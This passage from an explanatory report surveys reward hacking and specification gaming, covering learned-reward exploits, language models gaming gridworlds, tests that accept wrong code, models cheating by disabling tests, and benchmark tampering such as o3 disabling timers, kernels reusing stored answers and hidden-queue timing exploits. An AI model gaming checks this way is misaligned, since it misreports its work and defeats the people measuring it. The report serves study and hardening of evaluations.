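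The counts provide almost no evidence of how often gaming happens. Volunteers submit cases through an online form, and the list also includes older collections. Fourteen of the 62 entries credit *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, whose organisers had already chosen 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The list is meant for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. People are also more likely to notice and report a somersaulting tower than a reward model that makes summaries slightly too long.

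The rate of gaming for each kind of objective is also unknown, because nobody knows how many projects used each without incident. Suppose 1,000 projects used exact metrics and 5% involved gaming, while 70 used learned rewards and 10% did. A complete list would contain 50 cases with exact metrics and 7 with learned rewards, even though gaming was twice as common with learned rewards.

The mix of entries partly reflects what researchers were working on. Five of the seven learned-reward cases in the earlier copy come from two papers, published in 2017 and 2018. The later copy drops two entries and adds nine, and none of the nine involves a simulator flaw. Three of the additions have a learned reward or human judge, and another three concern chatbots and other language models trained to predict text.

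### Human judges and learned rewards in the same catalog

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The hand hovered in front of the object instead, which looked like success from that angle. As in Feldt's simulation, the score rested on a false record of what had happened, but here the error came from people judging from a single camera angle.

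A program that detected contact directly would have rejected the hovering hand, but contact sensors can also fail. In another task on the list, an agent was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. The agent found that, because of a bug in the environment, pressing an object against the sensor in a precise way left it switched on after contact ended.

In other cases, the flaw was in the trained model. One team trained a classifier to recognise images in which a robot had pushed an object to its target, and used the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0 while the object was still in the wrong place. The classifier's training data had not included that kind of failure.

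In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues reported three cases in which Atari agents exploited a learned estimate of what people wanted. In one, an agent playing Hero kept firing shots that narrowly missed a spider, because the reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit. In another, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge kept moving towards a key without picking it up. The real game score would not have rewarded either behaviour, so using it would have prevented these particular mistakes. But agents can exploit the real score too. Another agent, trained on the real score in Montezuma's Revenge, found a bug that let it stay in the treasure room and collect points without limit.

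### Gridworlds for language models

Most of the agents in these cases could do only one task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested general-purpose language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid environments from 2017. In each environment, a program computes a visible reward, which training can use, and a hidden score that represents what the designers want. The two differ in five environments and are identical in the other four.

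Boat Race is a simplified version of the Coast Runners problem. An agent earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. The agent can collect the visible reward by stepping on and off one tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it.

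Çağatan and Zhao presented the grids as text and first tested four models without training them on the tasks. In Absent Supervisor, all four scored higher on the visible reward than on the hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, out of about 40 possible on each. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth between two cells and continued even after it wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

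These first results are weak evidence of gaming, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. A model that doesn't know how it is being scored may take the short route just because it is short. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, compared with 48 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking without that instruction. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main problem, but the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models.

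A good hidden score can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The results for the two larger models were:

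| Environment and model size | Visible reward, before → after | Hidden score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

The two smaller models ended with hidden scores near zero in Absent Supervisor, far below their visible rewards, and learned the same back-and-forth exploit in Boat Race. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did better in Absent Supervisor, but each still had a gap of about 15 points between hidden score and visible reward. The final 7-billion figures for Absent Supervisor cover only two of three runs because the third stalled, and the 14-billion runs stopped before training had fully converged.

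In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, training on the visible reward raised the hidden score by at least 20 points in all four rows of the table, because the untrained models were so bad at the tasks. The models learned to move around the grid competently, and also to take the shortcuts that the visible reward allowed. Çağatan and Zhao write that this training fails to improve the hidden score and can lower it, which is a stronger claim than their baselines support.

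Several standard adjustments to training made little difference:

- A variant of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help.
- A small bonus for keeping the model's choices varied changed nothing in either environment, and a bonus ten times larger made its output incoherent.

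Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to poor exploration. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, so they never try the safe one. This explanation fits Boat Race well, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 by completing laps, slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. If a trained model had discovered laps, the visible reward would have given it no reason to prefer the exploit.

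Exploration is a less convincing explanation for Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe route, so a model that tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. None of the four adjustments changed this reward.

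## Test suites and answer checkers: when wrong answers pass

GenProg is the repair system that "fixed" a sorting program by returning an empty list. It takes a buggy program and a set of tests, randomly deletes, inserts or swaps pieces of code, and keeps the variants that do best on the tests. It has no other information about what the program is for, so any edit that makes the tests pass counts as a repair.

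GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015) and found correct repairs for only 2 of the bugs. Most of the reported patches from GenProg and a similar system did not pass their tests, and had been accepted because of mistakes in the scripts that ran the tests. The great majority of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature often removes the bug in it, and the deletion passes if no test covers the rest of the feature. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

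### What a finite set of tests leaves open

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Twenty tests check only twenty inputs, so for almost any task, endless wrong programs can pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives examples that a language model wrote when asked to find such programs. One was supposed to rewrite database queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried.

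Honest but wrong attempts can pass in the same way. Rajan found a program for drawing random samples that gave wrong results for skewed distributions. It passed because the checker only sampled from a standard bell curve.

Rajan's main audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model wrote supposedly incorrect patches for each task, and Rajan ran the project's own tests on them. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that wrong patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks (28.5%) and on 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Other papers still quote these figures. Rajan later compared the passing patches with the reference fixes and found that on three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks, only the correct fix had passed, so a later version lowered that figure to 11 of 49 (22.4%). The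 R2E-Gym figure is harder to check because Rajan did not keep the patches.

Even the corrected rate depends heavily on the attacker and on the definition of a wrong patch. A stronger model, shown 30 lines of the reference fix, found passing patches that behaved differently from the reference on 28 tasks. Without those lines, its rate was 32.0%. But a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be valid. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rate in the original audit dropped to 8.2%.

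These figures measure what a determined attacker can get past the tests, which may be far from what models submit when they are trying to solve the task. Rajan also checked patches that had already earned a reward or a place on a leaderboard:

| What Rajan checked | Wrong or hackable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2: tasks an attacker could pass wrongly | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1: tasks an attacker could pass wrongly | 9 of 112 | 8.0% |
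| SWE-smith: rewarded patches in training data | 324 of 5,016 | 6.5% |
| Open-SWE-Traces: rewarded patches in training data | 9 of 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1: passing patches from five leading models | 12 of 1,344 | 0.9% |

All of these are lower bounds, and language models made the final judgements. The two DeepSWE rows don't cover the same tasks, because Rajan left out tasks that had already been fixed or excluded before checking the leaderboard.

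### The same checker on harder tasks

A checker's error rate does not by itself tell us how many of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and that the solver is right with probability s. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

s / (s + 0.05(1 − s)).

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, about 95% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right 10% of the time, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so 69% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right 1% of the time, the share falls to about 17%. For 90% of accepted answers to be right in that last case, the checker could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

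Sampling more answers until one passes doesn't help, because the first accepted answer is no more likely to be right than any other accepted answer to the same task. Reinforcement learning has the same problem on hard tasks, where the policy is rarely right at first, so most of the reward can go to wrong answers.

A test suite accepts certain wrong programs every time and rejects the others every time, so the 5% false-positive rate depends on which wrong programs the solver tends to write. A different solver, or the same one after more training, can have a different rate on the same tests.

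### Errors that average out and errors that recur

Training is much more tolerant of errors that are redrawn at each attempt. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each group of attempts at a problem had a fixed probability p of having all its results flipped, with new draws every time the problem came up. If A is the relative score that GRPO gives an attempt under correct results, a flip turns it into −A, so on average the attempt receives

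(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

With 20% noise, the average score is 0.6A, which still pushes the policy in the right direction but more weakly, and the average falls to zero when the noise reaches 50%.

The results roughly followed this pattern. For Qwen3 8B, validation scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates were quite uncertain, and the interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping the results of individual attempts lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Only two runs used individual flips.

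The threshold at J = 0 in *Rate or Fate?* comes from a similar calculation. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, the paper's simplest model of GRPO gives

w′ = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is again the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Everything on the right except J is positive or squared, so J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer. Noise that leaves J positive only slows learning in this model, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a slower run may stop at a worse point. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, models with J at 0.3 finished with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 for clean training.

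Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, which test suites have. Suppose the tests for one task accept every right program and also the one kind of wrong program the model writes. J on that task is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward cannot separate right programs from wrong ones there, however high J is on average. More training doesn't cancel the error, because the same wrong program earns the same reward each time.

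*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* put recurring errors into an otherwise perfect checker for adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one version, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy reached 85.6% in training without these errors, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and ended at 0.6% when it was "python".

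The models' answers changed in more ways than the added word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up its output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures this difference by comparing the average true score of answers that contain the trigger with the group average. When a trigger was already common and its answers were worse than average, training collapsed. When its answers were better than average, training stalled at a plateau. Rare triggers with bad answers tended to disappear.

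A second experiment suggests that a checker's initial error rate can be a poor guide to how well the models will do. The checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and learning stalled once nearly every answer earned the reward. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse. A one-sided error seems to push the policy steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

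Recurring false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

### Training on tests with natural errors

All of those errors were planted. Zhang studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Within each of the three model families, Zhang compared two training arms, one rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Both arms used the same 250 exercises and computing budget, with five runs of 400 steps per arm.

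Zhang preregistered the main comparison. The original tests would count as benign if they lowered scores on new tasks by reliably less than 1.5 percentage points and the share of reward going to false positives did not rise. In the main family, models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on 292 new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on this inflated reward were not measurably worse.

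The small gap is less reassuring because the models learned little. Both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark. The 1.5-point margin was generous, since a loss that large would have erased at least half of the improvement, but the measured gap was far smaller.

A low-compute check before training predicted which exercises would tend to reward wrong answers. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded answers during training. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded answers on the exercises flagged by the check and 2.1% on the rest.

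"False positive" here means only that an answer passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, which have faults too. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives in the main family and confirmed real bugs in 47.57% of them (interval 36% to 61%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share of real bugs was 68.84% under an earlier set of rules, and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. The shares in the other two families were 45.37% and 62.78%, the latter after a less thorough audit. This part of the study was exploratory.

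Training could have amplified these errors. In 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one answer passed, every passing answer was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong answers in those groups. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded answers was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang also drew fresh samples from the untrained models and kept only those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 exercises Zhang examined, these samples contained the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' answers did. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the model had not converged on a single trick.

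Runs of 800 steps in two of the families also showed no growth, which fits Zhang's interpretation that training selected existing errors. This is fairly strong evidence for one family, but for the other the test would probably have missed a rise of four points.

### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that another simple checker did teach a model a shortcut. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a general rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker tests only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. Such an answer doesn't explain why trains go east or predict the direction of a new train.

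Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties. A list of names fails after the renaming, while a real rule still works. They trained two copies of the same model the same way, except that one was rewarded by the original checker and the other by a checker that includes the renaming. For the model trained with the original checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept widening. For the other model, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The stricter checker prevented the habit of listing names from forming, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would remove the habit from a model that already had it.

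The same shortcut appeared in released models. GPT-5-mini used it on no tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models tested took a combined 40 shortcuts on the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

Models in the GPT-4 family and the Ministral models never took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but the models that took the shortcut differ from those that didn't in many other ways, including capability. The comparison between the two training runs is better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though it comes from a single type of puzzle.

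### Cheating seeded by a few examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a more blatant exploit. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle and its test as two program files and can cheat by editing either one. A separate check, hidden from training, determines whether the model solved the original puzzle.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated and the researchers kept every solution that passed the test. After training on the solutions, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement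 learning, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, while their success on the real puzzles fell.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In another experiment with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the proportion of cheats. When 5% of the examples were cheats, cheating emerged later than at 10% or 20%, and in two of the three models it also levelled off at a lower rate.

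The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

### What could reconcile the results

All of these training experiments used an ordinary program as the checker, so the kind of scorer can't explain why one study found a gap of 0.20 points and another found cheating on nearly every attempt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on how many tasks accept the same mistake.

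They start from a case in which training has no effect on the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each answer y to a prompt ends up with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. For example, suppose a model starts out giving a right answer 60% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and a rejected answer 30% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the rejected answers disappear, but the ratio of right to wrong among accepted answers stays at six to one. This resembles Zhang's result, although Zhang trained without the penalty.

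Actual training takes small steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so making a wrong answer more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Training raises the wrong answer's probability on prompts where the checker accepts it and lowers it on prompts where the checker rejects it, and both effects spread to other prompts. In a simplified analysis, Li and colleagues find that the wrong answer becomes more likely overall when the share of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The share is weighted by how strongly the prompts influence one another. If it is 40%, training will tend to amplify the mistake while the pass rate is 20% and suppress it once the pass rate reaches 80%.

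Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right product and exactly one wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to an average of 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one.

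The 16.0% average comes from ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, the rise for a fully shared mistake was much larger, at about 66 percentage points. The effect of sharing disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. Large enough training steps amplified even a mistake that only one problem accepted.

Two repairs that seem equally good can therefore have different effects. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted one wrong answer shared by all the problems and another specific to each problem, then removed one kind or the other. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the problem-specific answers led to 90.9%. With larger training steps, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

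Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies disagree because their checkers' mistakes differ in whether one exploit works across tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP exercise is usually useless on the next, while disabling the test works on every Countdown puzzle. The same reasoning applies to Helff and colleagues' trains, where listing the cases works on every task, and to the word "python", which the corrupted checker accepted on every sum. Redrawn noise doesn't favour any particular answer, so the policy has nothing to learn from it.

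This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit all the results. It predicts that training suppresses mistakes confined to single exercises, but in Zhang's main family those mistakes persisted at the same rate. An exploit that works everywhere also isn't enough for a model to learn to cheat, since six of the eight models trained directly on Countdown never did. A policy must first produce the exploit occasionally, which the 1.2% of cheating examples made more likely.

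Difficulty may also matter. Helff and colleagues found most shortcuts on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts seldom earn a reward and training has little to reinforce except the exploit. Zhang's models passed the tests about half the time, and they were also small and trained on short exercises. Li and colleagues point out that Zhang has released the training answers, so researchers could use them to estimate how many exercises accept the same mistakes. A stronger test would train the same model on each of two flawed suites with equal error rates, one where a single mistake passes on every task and one where each mistake passes on only one task.

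## Timers, compilers and scoring code that the agent can reach

Some exact metrics are measurements, such as a program's running time. In many AI benchmarks, the machine that takes the measurement also runs the agent's code. The agent can then improve the number without improving the program, either by arranging for less work to happen while the clock runs or by interfering with the clock, which is tampering. NIST considers loopholes a particularly acute problem in tests of agents because agents can often write and run code or use the internet.

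### A tenfold speed-up with no faster code

Suppose that a function takes 10 seconds to process an input, and a scoring program times ten calls with the same input. The agent adds a cache, which stores each answer and returns it if the same input comes up again. The first call still takes 10 seconds, but the other nine take almost no time, so the mean is

(10 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 1 second.

The scoring program reports a tenfold speed-up, while a user with a new input still waits 10 seconds.

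The false gain depends on the timing procedure. With 100 identical calls, it would be a hundredfold. Many procedures also make a few untimed warm-up calls to bring the hardware to a steady speed. If these use the same input, the slow call happens before timing starts, and the reported speed-up is limited only by the time needed to look up the stored answer. Checking the outputs doesn't expose the problem, because they are all correct. Using a new input for each call would bring the mean back to 10 seconds.

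Whether a cache counts as gaming depends on how often the designer expects inputs to repeat, which the timer can't measure. A cache is a sensible improvement to a web server that receives the same request thousands of times.

### A compiler tuned to one benchmark

This problem arose in hardware benchmarking long before it arose with language models. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs SPEC CPU 2017, a suite of 43 benchmarks for comparing processors. SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r* describes one of the programs, which converts an XML document into a web page. The program's speed depends on both the processor and the compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions.

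In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to many published results for Intel processors. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the number at more than 2,600. According to the note, Intel's compiler had sped up a particular benchmark "using a priori knowledge". TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that SPEC found this in an internal audit and that the compiler's changes applied too narrowly for customers to expect the same gains.

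The processors did run the program that fast, and SPEC did not dispute the output. It objected because buyers use the score to predict how fast their own programs will run. Compiler engineers routinely add optimisations after studying well-known programs, and many of these help other programs too. SPEC therefore had to judge how widely this optimisation applied, which it could not do by timing the benchmark.

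### When the agent can see the scoring function

METR's June 2025 study found AI models interfering with how their performance was measured. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish.

METR reported that o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the likely reason for the difference was that models could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench.

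That explanation is plausible, because a model that can read the scoring code doesn't have to guess where the code's weaknesses are. But METR compared different tasks, not the same tasks with the code visible and hidden. The goal in RE-Bench is also to reach the highest possible score, which may itself encourage exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats METR's cases as useful examples but warns that the rates are specific to the tasks and to the software around the model. It recommends that any such report state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code.

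Pooled rates hide this difference. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites a later METR figure for GPT-5 of 18 out of 789 runs, or 2.3%, across both task sets. The pooled rate for o3 is 3.9%, but a different mix of tasks could put it anywhere between 0.7% and 30% without any change in o3's behaviour.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain o3's behaviour. Rogero reproduces METR's results for different prompts:

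| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, by contrast, an explicit instruction to complete laps helped a good deal.

Hiding the scoring code may also protect it less than it once did. METR's 2026 reports describe models that extracted hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

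### KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the computation in AI. Faster kernels save money, and their speed seems easy to measure. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 kernel-writing problems, from single operations such as matrix multiplication to entire neural networks. Each problem includes a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster one.

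The scoring program runs both versions on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It then times them over repeated trials and divides PyTorch's time by the new kernel's time to get the speed-up. The main metric is

fast_p = share of problems with a correct kernel and a speed-up greater than p.

For example, fast₁ is the share of problems on which the model wrote a kernel that was both correct and faster than PyTorch.

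In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code, but soon apologised and promised to revise its results. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

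*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, describes an exploit of this kind. The scoring code first ran the PyTorch version, which left the correct answer in memory. A kernel that did nothing could then return that region of memory and pass the correctness check. The check compared the numbers correctly, but its designers had assumed that a matching output must come from the kernel's own work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links this exploit to one of Sakana's matrix multiplication kernels.

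*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presented Sakana's revised work. The system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench problems, but the average fell to 1.49× without the problems that had known loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120×.

Some loopholes were in the problems rather than the scoring code. METR found KernelBench problems whose answers were always the same, such as taking the mean of a *softmax*. A softmax turns n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel can return this constant without reading the input and be correct every time. No output test can reject such a kernel, and arguably none should, because the problem doesn't require the work its designer intended.

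Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states, and estimates its running time in more than one way. They also used language models to check the kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors before the hardware test, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. These checks only determine which kernels go on to the hardware test, so a kernel that wrongly passes them must still produce the right output.

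### How later kernel benchmarks changed the measurement

The Stanford update made many of the problems larger. Dozens of the originals finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference in speed. The running time of the problem for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

The update also recommends comparing each result with the physical limits of the chip. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the relevant number format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time proves that something is wrong. But if the best real kernel needs 0.3 milliseconds, a false time of 0.2 milliseconds would still pass this check.

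*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models and found an exploit in the ReLU problem. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the size of the test input and returned the input. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speed-up of 374×. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative inputs caught most of the failures from such shortcuts.

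They also changed the baseline. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without its fast mode for matrix multiplication, which one line of code turns on. A kernel that called the same underlying library in fast mode therefore appeared to beat PyTorch. With both changes, the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch.

Most of this fall came from the new baseline, not from exposed shortcuts. On problems that combine several operations, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speed-up from 1.37× to 1.17× before the new baseline reduced it to 0.90×. An inflated score therefore does not prove that a model cheated, since the designer may have made the comparison too easy. GPT-5.5 could also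 write kernels faster than PyTorch's in some settings. In a lower-precision format where PyTorch already used the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× on the combined operations.

Zhang and colleagues then asked two language models to inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were real exploits. When the researchers had the models rewrite those kernels without seeing the test inputs or their dimensions, none of the exploits remained. This tests the effect of visibility more directly than METR's comparison because the problems were the same in both conditions, but it covers only four kernels.

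Even rare exploits matter because the benchmark keeps the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts. If 5% of attempts contain an undetected exploit, and the exploits are always fastest, the benchmark will select one on about 23% of problems (1 − 0.95⁵).

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) provides a breakdown of the exploits found in a large set of agent-written kernels. Its runtime checks and language-model reviewers rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common types were:

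| Exploit | Submissions | Where the measurement failed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than required | 259 (6.4%) | The correctness check tolerated the error |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | The kernel could alter the timer |
| Moving work to a queue the timer didn't record | 100 (2.5%) | The timer missed some of the work |
| Replaying stored outputs | 67 (1.6%) | The timed calls reused earlier inputs |

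The most common exploit was to lower numerical precision, which did not involve the timer. This is close to a practice that Zhang and colleagues consider normal, since PyTorch's fast mode gains speed by rounding numbers more coarsely. Whether lower precision is an exploit depends on what the task allows, so a benchmark has to state its precision rules.

Fixing one weakness often exposes another. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a contest in which one AI agent attacked a kernel benchmark and another repaired it. The attacker passed the initial correctness check and then returned zeros during timing. The defender started checking every timed output, so the attacker computed the right answer once and returned the cached copy after that. The defender then supplied a new input for every call. Each input was about 8 gigabytes, so the benchmark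 had to create and delete them one at a time.

The next three attacks failed, and the procedure labeled the benchmark robust. A separate evaluation with an Opus model then revealed another exploit. The timer counted only work on the GPU, and the exploit moved the computation to the CPU.

*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, has a rule against this. It requires that

- the submitted kernel be the code under measurement,
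- the work stay on the target chip,
- the benchmark check the output of every case,
- and the evaluator keep control of the measurement.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by timing an entire language-model system instead of a single kernel. Putting work on a hidden queue either delays the system's text or leads to wrong answers. Returning cached outputs is unlikely to work because later calculations use each kernel's output thousands of times under changing conditions. However, timing the whole system gives a weaker signal, since doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 5% of the total running time saves only 2.5% of that total.

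### Rewards for code that is both correct and fast

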